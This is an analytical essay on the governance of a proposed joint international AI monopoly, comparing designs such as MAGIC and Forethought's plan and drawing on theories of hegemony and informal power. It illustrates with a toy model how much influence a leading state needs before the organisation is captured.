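# Whether an international AI monopoly must give its leading members privileged influence

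## What a joint AI monopoly is, and what it means to capture one

An international AI monopoly is a proposed organisation through which many states would jointly develop artificial intelligence (AI) above an agreed level, while nobody else could. The states with the strongest AI industries may refuse to join unless they can steer it. But if one state directed the monopoly, that state could gain the dominance that the other members had joined to avoid.

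No joint AI monopoly exists. The idea comes from people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, and about superintelligence, the far more capable systems that might soon follow. A small number of companies, many of them American, are competing to build such systems, and governments have begun to treat the competition as their own. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers in a race between states: the other side may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Loss of control would hurt every country, including those that never raced. A single joint developer appeals to some researchers because it would have no rivals, so it could stop when a test went badly without falling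 behind.

Countries could slow an AI race in other ways. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, under which several companies in several countries would keep building AI, but more slowly. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* outlines a tiered scheme in which higher-risk AI would be subject to common safety standards and licences, very high-risk AI would be developed only in a joint international laboratory, and extreme-risk AI would be banned until adequate safety measures exist. The monopoly would then cover only the very high-risk tier, and most AI work would continue outside it.

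### Two designs for a sole developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a monopoly in the full sense. One highly secure facility would have the exclusive right to train AI above a set amount of computing power. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ floating point operations (individual arithmetic steps) per training run, which they would lower as better algorithms let smaller runs produce stronger systems. Signatory states would order the cloud-computing companies on their territory to prevent any larger run, and would check one another's compliance. They would also track specialised AI chips, and withhold the chips, their designs and the machines that make them from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

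Inside the facility, researchers would first try to build systems that were as capable as existing ones and that they could prove safe. If that worked, they would move slowly on to more capable systems. If it failed, they would stop and wait for new evidence. They would work in separate compartments, under background checks and non-disclosure agreements, on machines with no connection to the internet. The signatories would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific results first, perhaps a cure for a disease, because the facility could begin with narrow AI systems built for particular scientific tasks. Every member could have these results, since sharing knowledge with one more country costs almost nothing. Profits from general-purpose systems would come later.

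Hausenloy and colleagues say much less about who would be in charge. They set political feasibility aside and propose no voting rule or governing board. They imagine the United States and China as possible champions of the treaty and want every other country to have a credible promise that it can join. They suggest broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research, with researchers chosen for expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international representation. By their own account, a handful of American companies led the field, so a laboratory that hired for expertise would probably fill up with people from the leading country even without a vote by any government. The moratorium would also favor the leading country, because each government enforces it at home and the ban on the most capable companies would last only as long as their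 own government wanted it to.

Miotti and Wasil (2023) promise in *Taking control* that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of powerful AI. The phrase could mean one vote for each state, votes in proportion to population, or just a board on which some elected governments sit. These arrangements would put very different groups of countries in control.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and three co-authors, would create a joint international laboratory, GUARD, in Phase 1 of its three phases. In Phase 0, countries adopt laws and build institutions meant to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions so that these restraints survive rogue developers and rivalry between states. Phase 2 develops the science needed to build much more powerful AI and keep control of it. This order affects who could dominate the laboratory.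 If Phase 0 worked, the leading states would join GUARD after a halt at home, with less of a lead to bargain with than in the middle of a race, though they would still have their chips and engineers.

Miotti and his co-authors want a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed", so they are clearly aware of the danger of a single dominant state. Rendall and colleagues class their plan with proposals modelled on the 1946 plans for an international atomic authority, and expect it to meet some of the same obstacles. ControlAI, the advocacy group behind the plan, had already drawn on that precedent in *Cold War to Code War* (2024), which attributes the atomic plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even where humanity as a whole would gain.

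A later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), does specify who decides. It is a self-described work in progress from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and a simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. These decisions include the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, which anyone with enough computing power could use to run it. Forethought defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility, arguing that the United States already dominates AI and that the most likely alternative to an international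 project is American domination without one.

### What the organisation is for

How much influence is too much depends on what the organisation is supposed to achieve. Three purposes recur in these proposals. The organisation should end dangerous AI development elsewhere, keep any one state from having sole control of advanced AI, and share the benefits, including with countries that could never have built such systems themselves.

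Forethought lists all three among its aims. It wants at least a short-term monopoly, it wants to ensure that "no single country ends up with control over superintelligence", and it wants outsiders to benefit, partly to give them less reason to steal the technology or race to copy it. The first and third purposes are explicit in the MAGIC proposal. The second rests mostly on open membership, which is weak support because a state can belong to an organisation without having a say in it.

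An organisation could achieve some of these purposes and fail at others. Suppose one government took over the joint developer. It might enforce the ban on outside projects vigorously, because every outside project would now be its rival, and it might even go on distributing medicines and money. The first purpose would be achieved and the third partly achieved, but the second would have failed completely. If instead the organisation had perfectly equal votes but the leading AI state never joined, no single member would control it, and the most dangerous development would continue outside it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global AI project could become powerful compared with any single signatory state, which means that success would also make the organisation more valuable to capture.

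### Influence, privilege and capture

Influence is any effect a member has on what the organisation does. Every member has some, since it would otherwise have no reason to take part. Privileged influence is any influence a member has beyond what it would have if all members were equal, whether or not the rules provide for it. An organisation is captured when one member or a small group can use it for their own ends, against the organisation's stated purpose.

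Capture on this definition is an ability, so it can exist before anyone has done anything wrong. If one government could seize the data centres and the other members could not stop it, the organisation would already be captured, because everyone else would be relying on the restraint of that government and its successors. A group within the organisation could also be the captor, such as a few managers or engineers with unsupervised access to the model weights. A national monopoly has the same weakness. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American one could empower would-be dictators inside the United States.

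The political scientist Randall Stone's theory of informal governance names the different sources of a member's power. Formal power consists of the votes, vetoes, seats and other rights that the rules give a member. Blocking power, the ability to stop a decision, is very different from directing power, the ability to make the organisation act without the consent of others. Under the Forethought plan, the United States would have both. Its 52% of the votes would let it direct ordinary decisions. On major ones it could only block, because the other members' combined 48% falls short of the required two thirds. To pass a major decision, the United States would need roughly another 15% of the votes and the support of five more founders.

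Minor provisions can shift that balance. In the same plan, companies may buy part of a 23% block of shares but may not vote them. If companies bought the whole block and the organisation left those shares out of the count, the American share of the vote would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and the United States would meet the two-thirds requirement by itself. The only remaining check on major decisions would be the consent of the other founders.

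Informal power is the ability to get results by going around the normal procedures. A minister might telephone the head of the laboratory, or a government might hear about test results from its own citizens on the staff a week before the board does. Using this power causes resentment and damages trust, and eventually leads some members to stop cooperating. The charter doesn't record informal power, so someone who reads only the voting rules could badly misjudge who runs the organisation.

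Structural power depends on a state's outside option, which is what it can get by staying out of the organisation or leaving it. A state will join only if membership is worth more to it than that, a condition economists call the participation constraint. A country with no advanced AI industry has a poor outside option. Forethought suggests that if the United States built AGI alone, other countries would have comparatively little control over it or benefit from it, and at worst would lose all power over their future. A leading member, meaning a state whose AI capacity is so large that the organisation could not work without it, has a far better outside option. Its departure would also hurt everyone who stayed, since the moratorium would no longer cover the most capable developers. Together these give the leading member structural power, and it may never have to threaten to leave because the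 others can work out what would happen if it did.

Treaty drafters can strengthen such leverage without intending to. Suppose states ban advanced AI development until a joint project is ready to take over, and agree that the ban cannot end until a particular country has joined the project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that this country would gain considerable influence over whether the agreement stays in force. The country could prolong the ban for everyone by declining to join.

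### Three hard cases

In the first case, a leading member vetoes a large training run because it thinks the run unsafe, and the other members disagree. The veto is privileged influence if the others have no equivalent, but it is not capture, because the member has only blocked an action and has not made the organisation do anything for it. The result is also close to what the organisation would choose when in doubt, since Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC stop building whenever researchers cannot show that a system is safe. The veto does delay or prevent the benefits of the blocked system. It would become capture if the member were secretly training a similar system at home. Each veto would then delay the joint developer while its most powerful member pulled ahead, and the member would be using the organisation against both the first purpose and the second. Whether a veto is harmless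 therefore depends on inspections good enough to find hidden training runs, including those on the territory of the state that holds the veto.

In the second case, the rules let the members elect the director, but by custom they always elect the leading member's candidate. This is informal power, since the charter gives no such right and the other members could end the custom by voting differently. Whether it amounts to capture depends on the director's job. If the director carries out the board's decisions and the board can dismiss them, the leading member gains prestige, a sympathetic hearing and some control over the agenda. In a laboratory built like MAGIC, the post could matter much more. Researchers there would work in sealed compartments, and their findings would be vetted before even the signatory states saw them. A director who ran the vetting could decide what the other governments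 knew, and governments that do not know what the laboratory has built cannot object to how it is used. The custom alone is a privilege, but combined with control over information and access to the model weights, it becomes capture without anyone breaking a rule.

In the third case, the leading member has the AI trained to favour its own government. It could have this written into the model specification, the document that says how an AI system should behave and whose instructions it should follow, or have it trained into the system with no written trace. This is capture, because the AI would serve the leading member on any question that mattered to that member, while governments and companies in every member state might come to depend on it. One state would have gained sole control of advanced AI through the system itself, even if the board still met and the votes were still equal. The benefits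 would also be compromised, because the other members would be receiving a tool that worked against them.

A vote in favour would not change that judgement. Under the Forethought rules, the AI's basic aims count as a major decision, so the United States could not impose such a change with its 52%. It would have to persuade the other members or bypass them through the companies that train the AI. If the others agreed under pressure, or without understanding what they were approving, the organisation would still have lost its second purpose. Some kinds of national bias are less serious. A system that worked best in the leading member's language, or leaned towards its legal traditions on free speech, would show that member's influence and perhaps its privilege. The system would be captured if it took that government's side when governments disagreed.

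## Whether cooperation needs a dominant state

A leading member can ask for privileged influence because the others believe that the organisation would fail without it. Political economists began debating a general form of this belief in the 1970s, when the American share of world output had fallen and they wondered whether open trade would decline too. The simplest form of hegemonic stability theory, as they called it, holds that states cooperate well when one state, the hegemon, has far more power than any other, and badly otherwise. *International Political Economy* (Cohen, 2008) recounts how the theory led American research on the world economy for two decades and then faded. Its critics argued that states can often cooperate without a dominant power. If they were right, a joint AI monopoly might have less need to grant a dominant member privileged influence.

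### The benefactor and the enforcer

The economist Charles Kindleberger developed the theory to explain the depression of the 1930s. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) sets out his reasoning. A stable world economy is a public good, so every country benefits from it whether or not it has contributed. A small or medium-sized country knows that its contribution will hardly affect the result, so it contributes nothing and hopes that others will. Only a very large country has both the means and the motive to act alone. It has to keep its market open in a recession, lend in a crisis and manage exchange rates. Between the wars, Britain could no longer do these things and the United States did not want to. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs "one stabilizer".

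Charles Kindleberger had little faith in medium-sized countries. According to a 1973 notice of his book in Kirkus Reviews, he thought France was too small to be made to take responsibility, but large enough that its irresponsibility did harm. France obstructed the other countries over war reparations and the gold standard.

Kindleberger borrowed his logic from another economist, Mancur Olson, who had worked out when one member of a group will buy something for everybody. If the total benefit to the group is B, the cost is C, and one state gets a fraction F of the benefit, that state will pay the whole cost alone when F × B is greater than C. Suppose B = 100 and C = 30. A state with a 15% share would pay 30 to gain 15, so it does nothing. A state with a 40% share would pay 30 to gain 40, so it acts, and the other states get the remaining 60 for free. This is why Olson expected small members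 to exploit large ones. He also expected the group to get too little of the good, because the paying state stops buying once the next unit costs more than its own share of that unit's benefit, even if the group as a whole would gain from more.

A state that gains from paying for cooperation even when all others free-ride does not need privileges as an incentive, so extra votes would only be a bonus. Kindleberger's version of the argument that cooperation needs a dominant state became the standard one in academic debate, but it gives a leading AI state no claim to special treatment.

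Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner described a more self-interested hegemon. In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), Krasner wrote that governments want political power and social stability as well as income and growth. Free trade raises incomes everywhere, but small and less developed countries come to depend on it more than the hegemon does. The hegemon would lose least if trade stopped, so it can threaten to stop it, which gives it what the previous section called structural power. It can also reward other countries with access to its large home market, or punish them by withholding grants and undercutting their exports elsewhere. Krasner thought military force was an inefficient way to change another country's economic policy. Gilpin believed that dominant powers build international institutions around their own interests. On this view, a hegemon leads partly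 because leadership gives it influence over other countries.

The two versions also differ over what states want. Kindleberger assumed that all countries would welcome stability if they could organise it. Gilpin and Krasner allowed that a state might refuse a bargain that would benefit everyone, because a rival would gain more and become a threat. Governments that regard AI as a source of military power are likely to worry about rivals' gains in this way.

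The historical evidence that cooperation needs a dominant state is mixed. Krasner compared six periods since the early nineteenth century and found that trade was mostly, though not always, more open when one state was dominant. The period after 1970 was a harder test. Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner had all predicted that American decline would make the world economy less stable and less open. The American share of the output of the OECD, a group of industrial democracies, had dropped from 57.7% in 1953 to 40.4% in 1970. Yet Webb and Krasner found that international trade kept growing faster than output. A defender of the theory can answer that the United States had not declined far enough. Its share was still 39.8% in 1986, and its economy was almost twice the size of the Soviet Union's. Webb and Krasner also thought that the security version of the theory, which considers the rivalry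 with the Soviet Union, could help to explain why trade had stayed open. Because the United States was still dominant, the period can't settle whether cooperation survives without a dominant state.

### Small groups and surviving institutions

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, called the two versions of the theory "benevolent" and "coercive". He argued that both depend on two assumptions: that the issue at stake is a public good, and that states cannot act collectively to provide it. He thought the second was probably false. He used simple formal models to show that a hegemon's decline can even leave the group better off, with the gains distributed more fairly.

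In the earlier example, a group might replace the leader if the state with the 40% share lost interest and three states with 15% each agreed to split the cost. Each would pay 10 and gain 15. None could profit by dropping out, because the other two would gain only 30 between them, exactly what the good costs, and would have no reason to continue. If there were a fourth state with a 15% share, any one of the four could hope that the other three would pay, so the group would need some way to hold its members to the agreement. Small groups have an advantage because each member can see that the arrangement depends on its contribution.

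Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, supported Snidal's conclusion but thought his defence of it ill-founded, and built a different model to reach it. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of the G7, takes a position between one leader and none. It proposes that this group of seven rich countries acts as the world economy's stabiliser. On that view, power must still be concentrated in a few countries, and they need an institution to overcome mistrust and the temptation to renege.

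Randall Stone, whose account of informal power appeared in the previous section, later took the objection further with two colleagues. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) models a scheme in which the largest state decides which states should contribute and how much effort each must make. If a contributor shirks, the leader is supposed to punish it by temporarily halting the whole scheme. Small states have the most reason to shirk, because their contributions add little to what they receive. A very large leader also finds it hard to make them believe the threat, because a halt would hurt the leader most.

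Stone and colleagues ran the model on thousands of randomly generated sets of states. Where there were many small states, the contributors made up about 44% of the potential coalition's total size when the leader was relatively small, and about 32% when it was large. The large leader demanded over 50% more effort than the small one. Cooperation thus became broader but less demanding as the leader declined.

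The result depends on the assumption that every contributor makes the same effort. Stone and colleagues assumed this because most real agreements set contributions by a general rule. They acknowledge that if the leader could set separate terms for each country, the best arrangement would include every country, but they left this possibility out because they considered it unrealistic. The assumption matters for privileged influence because a founding treaty for an AI monopoly could well contain separate terms, as Forethought's proposal already does by giving members unequal votes.

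In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) accepted that hegemons had often helped to create international institutions, but denied that the institutions needed them afterwards. He argued that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so an institution can survive in conditions under which nobody could have founded it. Once governments have rules and a place to meet, they can settle each new issue more easily than the last. They can also see who keeps promises, and a state that cheats on one question may lose cooperation on others.

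Kindleberger responded with a review essay, *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation* (1986), and "inertial" fairly describes some of what Keohane had in mind. Keohane's *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016) restated his view that cooperation could persist after the United States had lost its ability to make and enforce the rules.

Keohane's argument is only partly reassuring for anyone founding an AI monopoly. Such an organisation would have no established habits or reputations to sustain it at first, so it would depend most on the leading states just when they were deciding whether to join. Keohane thought that states could found institutions without a hegemon if they shared strong enough interests, but he did not think it would be easy. He was also pessimistic about joint research, which is much of what an AI monopoly would do. Weak states have much to gain from sharing research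 and little to contribute, so they are eager to join but reluctant to spend. "Without the strong states, the enterprise as a whole will fail," Keohane wrote. He cited evidence that commercial and national rivalries had blocked much of the International Energy Agency's cooperation on energy research. His account of joint research is a reason to include the strong states, but it does not show that one of them has to be in charge.

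### What an AI monopoly would provide

A joint AI monopoly would mainly offer safety from a race and access to the AI, and the economists' arguments apply differently to each.

Safety from an AI race is a public good. If nobody builds an AI that escapes human control, every country is safe from it, including those that gave up nothing, and one country's safety does not reduce another's. But a single state cannot provide this good in the way Olson described. However careful the United States was, a reckless project in another country could still cause the disaster. Every state able to build dangerous AI has to stop, or others have to stop it.

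There are few such states. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A deal between two governments could therefore provide most of the safety, which supports Snidal's case for cooperation in small groups. Krasner, however, expected a few very large states at different levels of development to keep their economies closed, because the less developed ones would fear dependence and the advanced ones could not force them to open up. A government that is behind in AI might likewise suspect that a halt would make its disadvantage permanent.

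In Olson's example the good cost 30 whoever paid for it, but in an AI race the leading state would lose the most by stopping. Suppose it still expects to gain 40 from a safe world but values its lead at 50. It will refuse to stop, although the other countries would gain 60 if it did. They could offer it something worth a little more than 10 and still come out far ahead. They might offer money, a larger share of the benefits, or privileged influence, which Stone and the political scientist G. John Ikenberry treat as one side of a bargain between strong and weak states.

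The claim that a leading state must have privileges is sounder on this basis than on Kindleberger's, but it depends on how dangerous that state thinks the race is. If its government believed that racing would probably kill its own citizens, it might value a safe world at 60 or 70. It would then stop without any reward, provided its rivals stopped too. A government that thinks the danger remote would ask for much more than 10. The leading state's government also has an incentive to sound less worried than it is, since the others will offer more to a state that seems ready to refuse a deal.

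Access to the AI is different, because the organisation could withhold it. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a company running a model on its own computers can restrict, degrade or end a foreign customer's service. Withholding would not work perfectly, because some developers publish their model weights. In late 2025, the best of these open models were roughly three to six months or more behind the closed ones, depending on the measure. A monopoly could avoid making its own models available this way by keeping their weights secret, unless somebody stole them.

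Where members can easily exclude others, the free-rider problem largely disappears. In the model by Stone and colleagues, every state then contributes, because a state that contributes nothing gets nothing, so no hegemon has to make up for free riders. However, easy exclusion also makes a large leader more likely to prefer an exclusive club to an institution open to all. If exclusion is difficult, the same leader will invest in building an institution, since it suffers most from free riders.

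A leading AI state could easily deny other countries access to its models, which suggests that it would choose the club. But excluding countries has a drawback when their cooperation is needed for safety, which is partly why Forethought wants outsiders to benefit. Stone and colleagues give a similar explanation of American policy after 1945. The United States could have exploited its weakened allies, but it built open institutions because it needed those allies to be prosperous enough to resist the Soviet Union.

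The organisation could encourage safety by sharing its AI's benefits only with countries that observed the ban and admitted inspectors. This would give small states a reason to comply without anyone having to dominate them. The incentive would be weaker for a state that can build equally good AI at home, since it would lose little by being shut out.

### A coalition of middle powers

The most developed plan for cooperation without a dominant state is the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. Its 29 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They address "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing power that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that such a country must currently either rely on American or Chinese systems, whose owners may cut it off or misuse its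 data, or use less AI and fall behind economically and militarily.

Abecassis and colleagues want these countries to build frontier models together. They argue that training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users. Countries can therefore share the large fixed cost of training and each pay for their own use. The partners would have a few core facilities and license the resulting models to members. They would also pool the expensive work of cleaning and labelling data, and bet on new methods, particularly for making AI reliable, instead of trying to match the largest companies' spending.

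Talent is one of the stronger advantages of a coalition without the United States and China, though it may be overstated. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than those two. The count includes people who left home long ago for an American company. Some might return for a good salary and a project they believed in, but the figure includes potential recruits as well as researchers already working in those countries.

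The computing figures are less encouraging. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, in clusters recorded by the research group Epoch AI. China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, about 7% of the American total. Europe plans to narrow the gap with five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. Even if all five open on time, they would add only about half of what the United States already had in October 2025. The chips would also be spread over several sites, and Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrated computing power performs somewhat better.

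One projection from past trends is that the most expensive training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in the same years. Other forecasts are far higher. The head of Anthropic had anticipated training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times that projection for the year. The projections also cover only one run or one cluster, while a company at the frontier needs many experiments and may build several clusters.

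American spending in 2026 has made the coalition's task harder. The blueprint put American companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at more than $300 billion, and the largest companies planned to spend considerably more in 2026. Much of that money goes on serving customers, so a coalition could train one good model without matching it. The European Union's commitments of more than €20 billion would still buy roughly one leading cluster at the projected 2028 price, but keeping up year after year would cost much more than governments have promised.

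The leading companies may also be pulling ahead by using AI to do AI research. Abecassis and colleagues warn that followers would fall further behind once AI could match top experts at this work. A coalition has less time to catch up as AI approaches that point. The coalition might still produce a capable model that is some way behind the best but useful for public services or defence.

A more basic weakness is that the coalition would need American chips. The blueprint assumes continued access to advanced hardware, "much of which is sold by U.S. companies", and says that ending this dependence would require a parallel investment in semiconductors. The United States could therefore slow the project by restricting exports, so it would have structural power over an organisation that it had never joined and that existed largely to escape its influence.

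If the coalition succeeded anyway, the world would have another frontier developer alongside the American and Chinese ones. Abecassis and colleagues write that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier", and they want it to strengthen its members' economies, armed forces and negotiating position. The partnership would help prevent any one state from having sole control of advanced AI and would share the benefits more widely, but it would do nothing by itself to end dangerous development elsewhere. A third competitor could also make the race worse if the leaders sped up in response. States have concluded treaties without the great powers, as they did on landmines, but a ban on frontier AI that left out the countries with 90% of the computing power would leave most of the danger in place.

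The coalition could become a monopoly only if the leading states stopped racing, and it was supposed to avoid the need to persuade them to stop. The coalition might still make them easier to persuade. Countries with a respectable model of their own could refuse to join a monopoly on humiliating terms, so the leading state might settle for less influence than it could demand from countries with no alternative. But to gain that advantage, the middle powers would have to spend several years and tens of billions of dollars taking part in the race they wanted to end.

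## The bargain between strong and weak members

A leading state and its weaker partners would have to settle how much influence each should have in a joint AI monopoly. Political scientists have described two forms of settlement. In G. John Ikenberry's version, a strong state accepts limits on its power in return for the lasting consent of the others. In Randall Stone's looser version, weak states get more votes than their strength would justify, and the strong state overrides the rules when it cares enough about the result.

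### Restraint in return for consent

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asked what states do with the power they gain by winning a major war. The winner can dominate weaker states and prevail in its disputes with them, abandon them and go home, or try to build an order that they will support willingly. To build such an order, it has to persuade them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them, and its word alone is unlikely to be enough.

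Ikenberry thinks institutions can make the reassurance believable. The winner joins organisations whose rules limit how it may use its advantage, and the weaker states commit themselves to an order the winner largely designed. The winner gives up some immediate gains for an arrangement that should serve it for decades. Ikenberry compares the result with a constitution, which limits what a party can do after it wins an election, so the losers can accept defeat because they know it will be limited and temporary.

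A large gap in power makes this bargain easier to reach, because the leader can offer more and the other states have more reason to fear it. It also helps if the states are democracies, whose commitments Ikenberry considers harder to undo. In the settlement of 1815, a proposed security guarantee failed mainly because the states, most of them far from democratic, could not bind themselves convincingly. Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended on the eccentric Tsar Alexander. In 1919 a bargain was within reach, and Ikenberry blames its failure partly on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness. By 1945 the United States had a much larger lead, and European governments were eager to bind it to commitments. They could also see how American policy was made and argue their case in Washington, which made American promises easier to trust.

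The American example does not fit the theory perfectly. Ikenberry himself writes that the United States tried to lock other states into the new institutions while leaving itself as free as possible. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that interlocking institutions such as NATO limit a hegemon's power. Ikenberry returned to his argument in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), after the Iraq War and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-1945 order. If rules restrain a leader only while its government wants restraint, weaker states get very little in return for their consent.

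An AI monopoly would also differ from the 1945 settlement in its timing. A country that has just won a war can expect the others to recover, so it has a reason to fix the rules early. A government that leads in AI may expect its lead to widen, particularly if its AI is speeding up its research. It could hope to get better terms by waiting, but weaker states would want to sign soon, while they still had something to offer. The leader would have reason to hurry only if it feared losing its lead, or feared that somebody might lose control of the technology.

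### Votes in ordinary times, overrides in a crisis

Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, starts from the problem that strong states cannot credibly promise to accept decisions that go against them. Suppose an AI monopoly decides everything by majority vote and the leading member promises to obey. Some years later, the majority votes to move the main data centres out of that member's territory. The leading member can accept the decision, or it can leave and restart its own AI programme. If leaving is better for it, it will probably leave, and every other member could have predicted this when they signed. The government that made the promise may have been sincere, but a later government would face the same choice. A country with no AI industry can make the same promise credibly, because leaving would hurt it more than an unwelcome vote.

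The other members have to choose between an organisation that sometimes gives way to the leader and one that the leader may desert in a crisis. They give way because the leader's departure would hurt them. Stone describes the result as an exchange over time, which the members rarely write down. When the leader cares intensely about a question, the others let it take temporary control. In ordinary times the formal rules apply, and these give weak states a larger share of the votes than their strength would justify.

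The leader does not need a written right to take control, since it can use its informal power, and other states tend to defer to it when their own main interests are not at stake. The founders can, however, decide how damaging this interference will be to the leader, usually through bad publicity. The leader will interfere all the time if the damage is too small, and may lose interest in the organisation if it is too great.

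Stone thinks the difficulty of influencing an institution informally depends mostly on who makes its decisions. A court is hard to influence because judges have to justify their rulings with legal reasons. An executive with wide discretion is much easier to influence, since a telephone call may be enough. A council of governments falls somewhere between, because its debates are visible but a powerful member can still affect its agenda.

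Weak states also have a participation constraint. They judge the organisation by both the votes they have and the overrides they expect, and if the overrides become too frequent or too harmful, they are better off leaving. A leader that wants their cooperation has to hold back before that point. In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone (2011) concludes that informal governance exists mainly to serve powerful states, while formal rules generally protect the weak.

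The introduction to *Controlling Institutions* gives one example of an institution failing because it accommodated a powerful member too little, and one of an institution failing because it did so too much. The United States bypassed the United Nations Security Council when it would not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) followed American preferences so closely that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. Much of the evidence for Stone's theory comes from studies of IMF and World Bank lending. Not everyone who studies informal practices agrees that power explains them. Stone reports Kleine's finding that governments making European Union law departed from the voting rules mostly to help one another with political trouble at home.

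Stone's argument gives a leading AI state a stronger claim to privileged influence than Ikenberry's does. In Ikenberry's account, the leader's reward is the order itself, and it should accept limits. Stone argues that limits will break if they ignore the leader's most intense interests, so the founders might as well allow some overrides and get extra votes for weak members in return.

A joint AI laboratory would strain this exchange in two ways. Its managers would need wide discretion, and much of their work would be secret, so a leading member could interfere easily and with little fear of publicity. The exchange also depends on the leader's control being temporary. The other members can be stricter next time if the leader pushes through a loan on soft terms, but they cannot take back the model weights if it uses a crisis to copy them. The leader might then have everything it wanted from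 the organisation, and the others' threat to leave would no longer restrain it.

### Joining because staying out has become worse

The limit on abuse in Stone's theory depends on what weak states would have if they left. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber pointed out that strong states can change this. Gruber objected to the common assumption that voluntary cooperation must benefit everyone who takes part. Some members may be worse off than before the organisation existed. They join because the others have what Gruber calls "go-it-alone power", the ability to set up the new arrangement, and profit from it, without them. Once the others go ahead, the old situation is no longer available, and a state that preferred it must choose between joining on poor terms and staying outside alone.

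Gruber's main examples are European monetary union and NAFTA, the free-trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), Gruber argues that nobody bullied the Mexican and Canadian governments into NAFTA, and that they joined an agreement they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" because they did not want their neighbours to go ahead without them.

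In *Rethinking the Rational Foundations of Supranational Governance* (1999), Gruber also suggests a less flattering explanation for the courts and councils that such agreements create. The governments that sign an agreement worry that their successors at home may dislike it. Shared institutions make the agreement less burdensome for those successors, so they have less reason to wreck it. A council in which weak states have generous voting rights may therefore show only that the founders wanted to keep unhappy members from causing trouble. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, welcomed Gruber's insight into why states join institutions but disagreed with his explanation of why such institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

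Gruber's point applies to Forethought's plan. If the most likely alternative is American domination, as Forethought argues, other countries may well sign, but that would show only that they preferred a minority share to nothing. They might still have preferred a world in which nobody was racing to build AGI.

The United States could build advanced AI alone, but it would need other countries' cooperation to be safe, which limits its go-it-alone power. A country that could build dangerous AI, or that supplies essential parts of the chip industry, can therefore hurt the United States by staying out. If a country with neither capability refuses to join, the United States will not worry much.

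### How much influence is too little or too much

A simple model, which is an illustration with made-up numbers, can combine these arguments. Let s be the leader's influence over the organisation, from 0 for none to 1 for complete control. Membership is worth 40 + 100s to the leader, and its outside option is worth 80. It joins if

40 + 100s ≥ 80, which means s ≥ 0.4.

Membership is worth 90 − 100s to the other states, and their outside option is worth 30. They join if

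90 − 100s ≥ 30, which means s ≤ 0.6.

Suppose also that the organisation fails in its purpose when s is above 0.5, because the leader can then use it for its own ends. A workable bargain must give the leader at least 0.4 and at most 0.5.

The two sides could also agree on 0.55. Both would prefer that to staying apart, but the organisation they founded would be captured. The others might accept because they wanted the medicines and the money, or because they would be even worse off outside. So a treaty can satisfy every government that signs it and still fail to prevent one state from dominating.

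The leader's minimum rises with its outside option:

| Leader's outside option | Least influence it accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.4 | Workable bargains from 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.5 | One workable bargain, at exactly 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | Both sides would join at 0.6, but the purpose fails |
| 110 | 0.7 | No agreement |

If the leader's outside option rises to 100, perhaps because its companies have made a breakthrough, it demands 0.6 and no workable bargain remains. The others would still barely agree to join, so there would be no walkout to warn the founders. Fear lowers the leader's demand, because the 40 in the formula includes the value the leader places on safety. If a serious accident raised the 40 to 60 while the outside option stayed at 80, the leader would settle for 0.2.

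Money could also help. Suppose the leader's outside option is 100, and the others offer it influence of 0.5 and a payment worth 10. The leader gets 40 + 50 + 10 = 100, the others keep 90 − 50 − 10 = 30, and both sides are just willing to join. The payment works only if the leader will accept money in place of influence, and a government that wants influence for military security may refuse.

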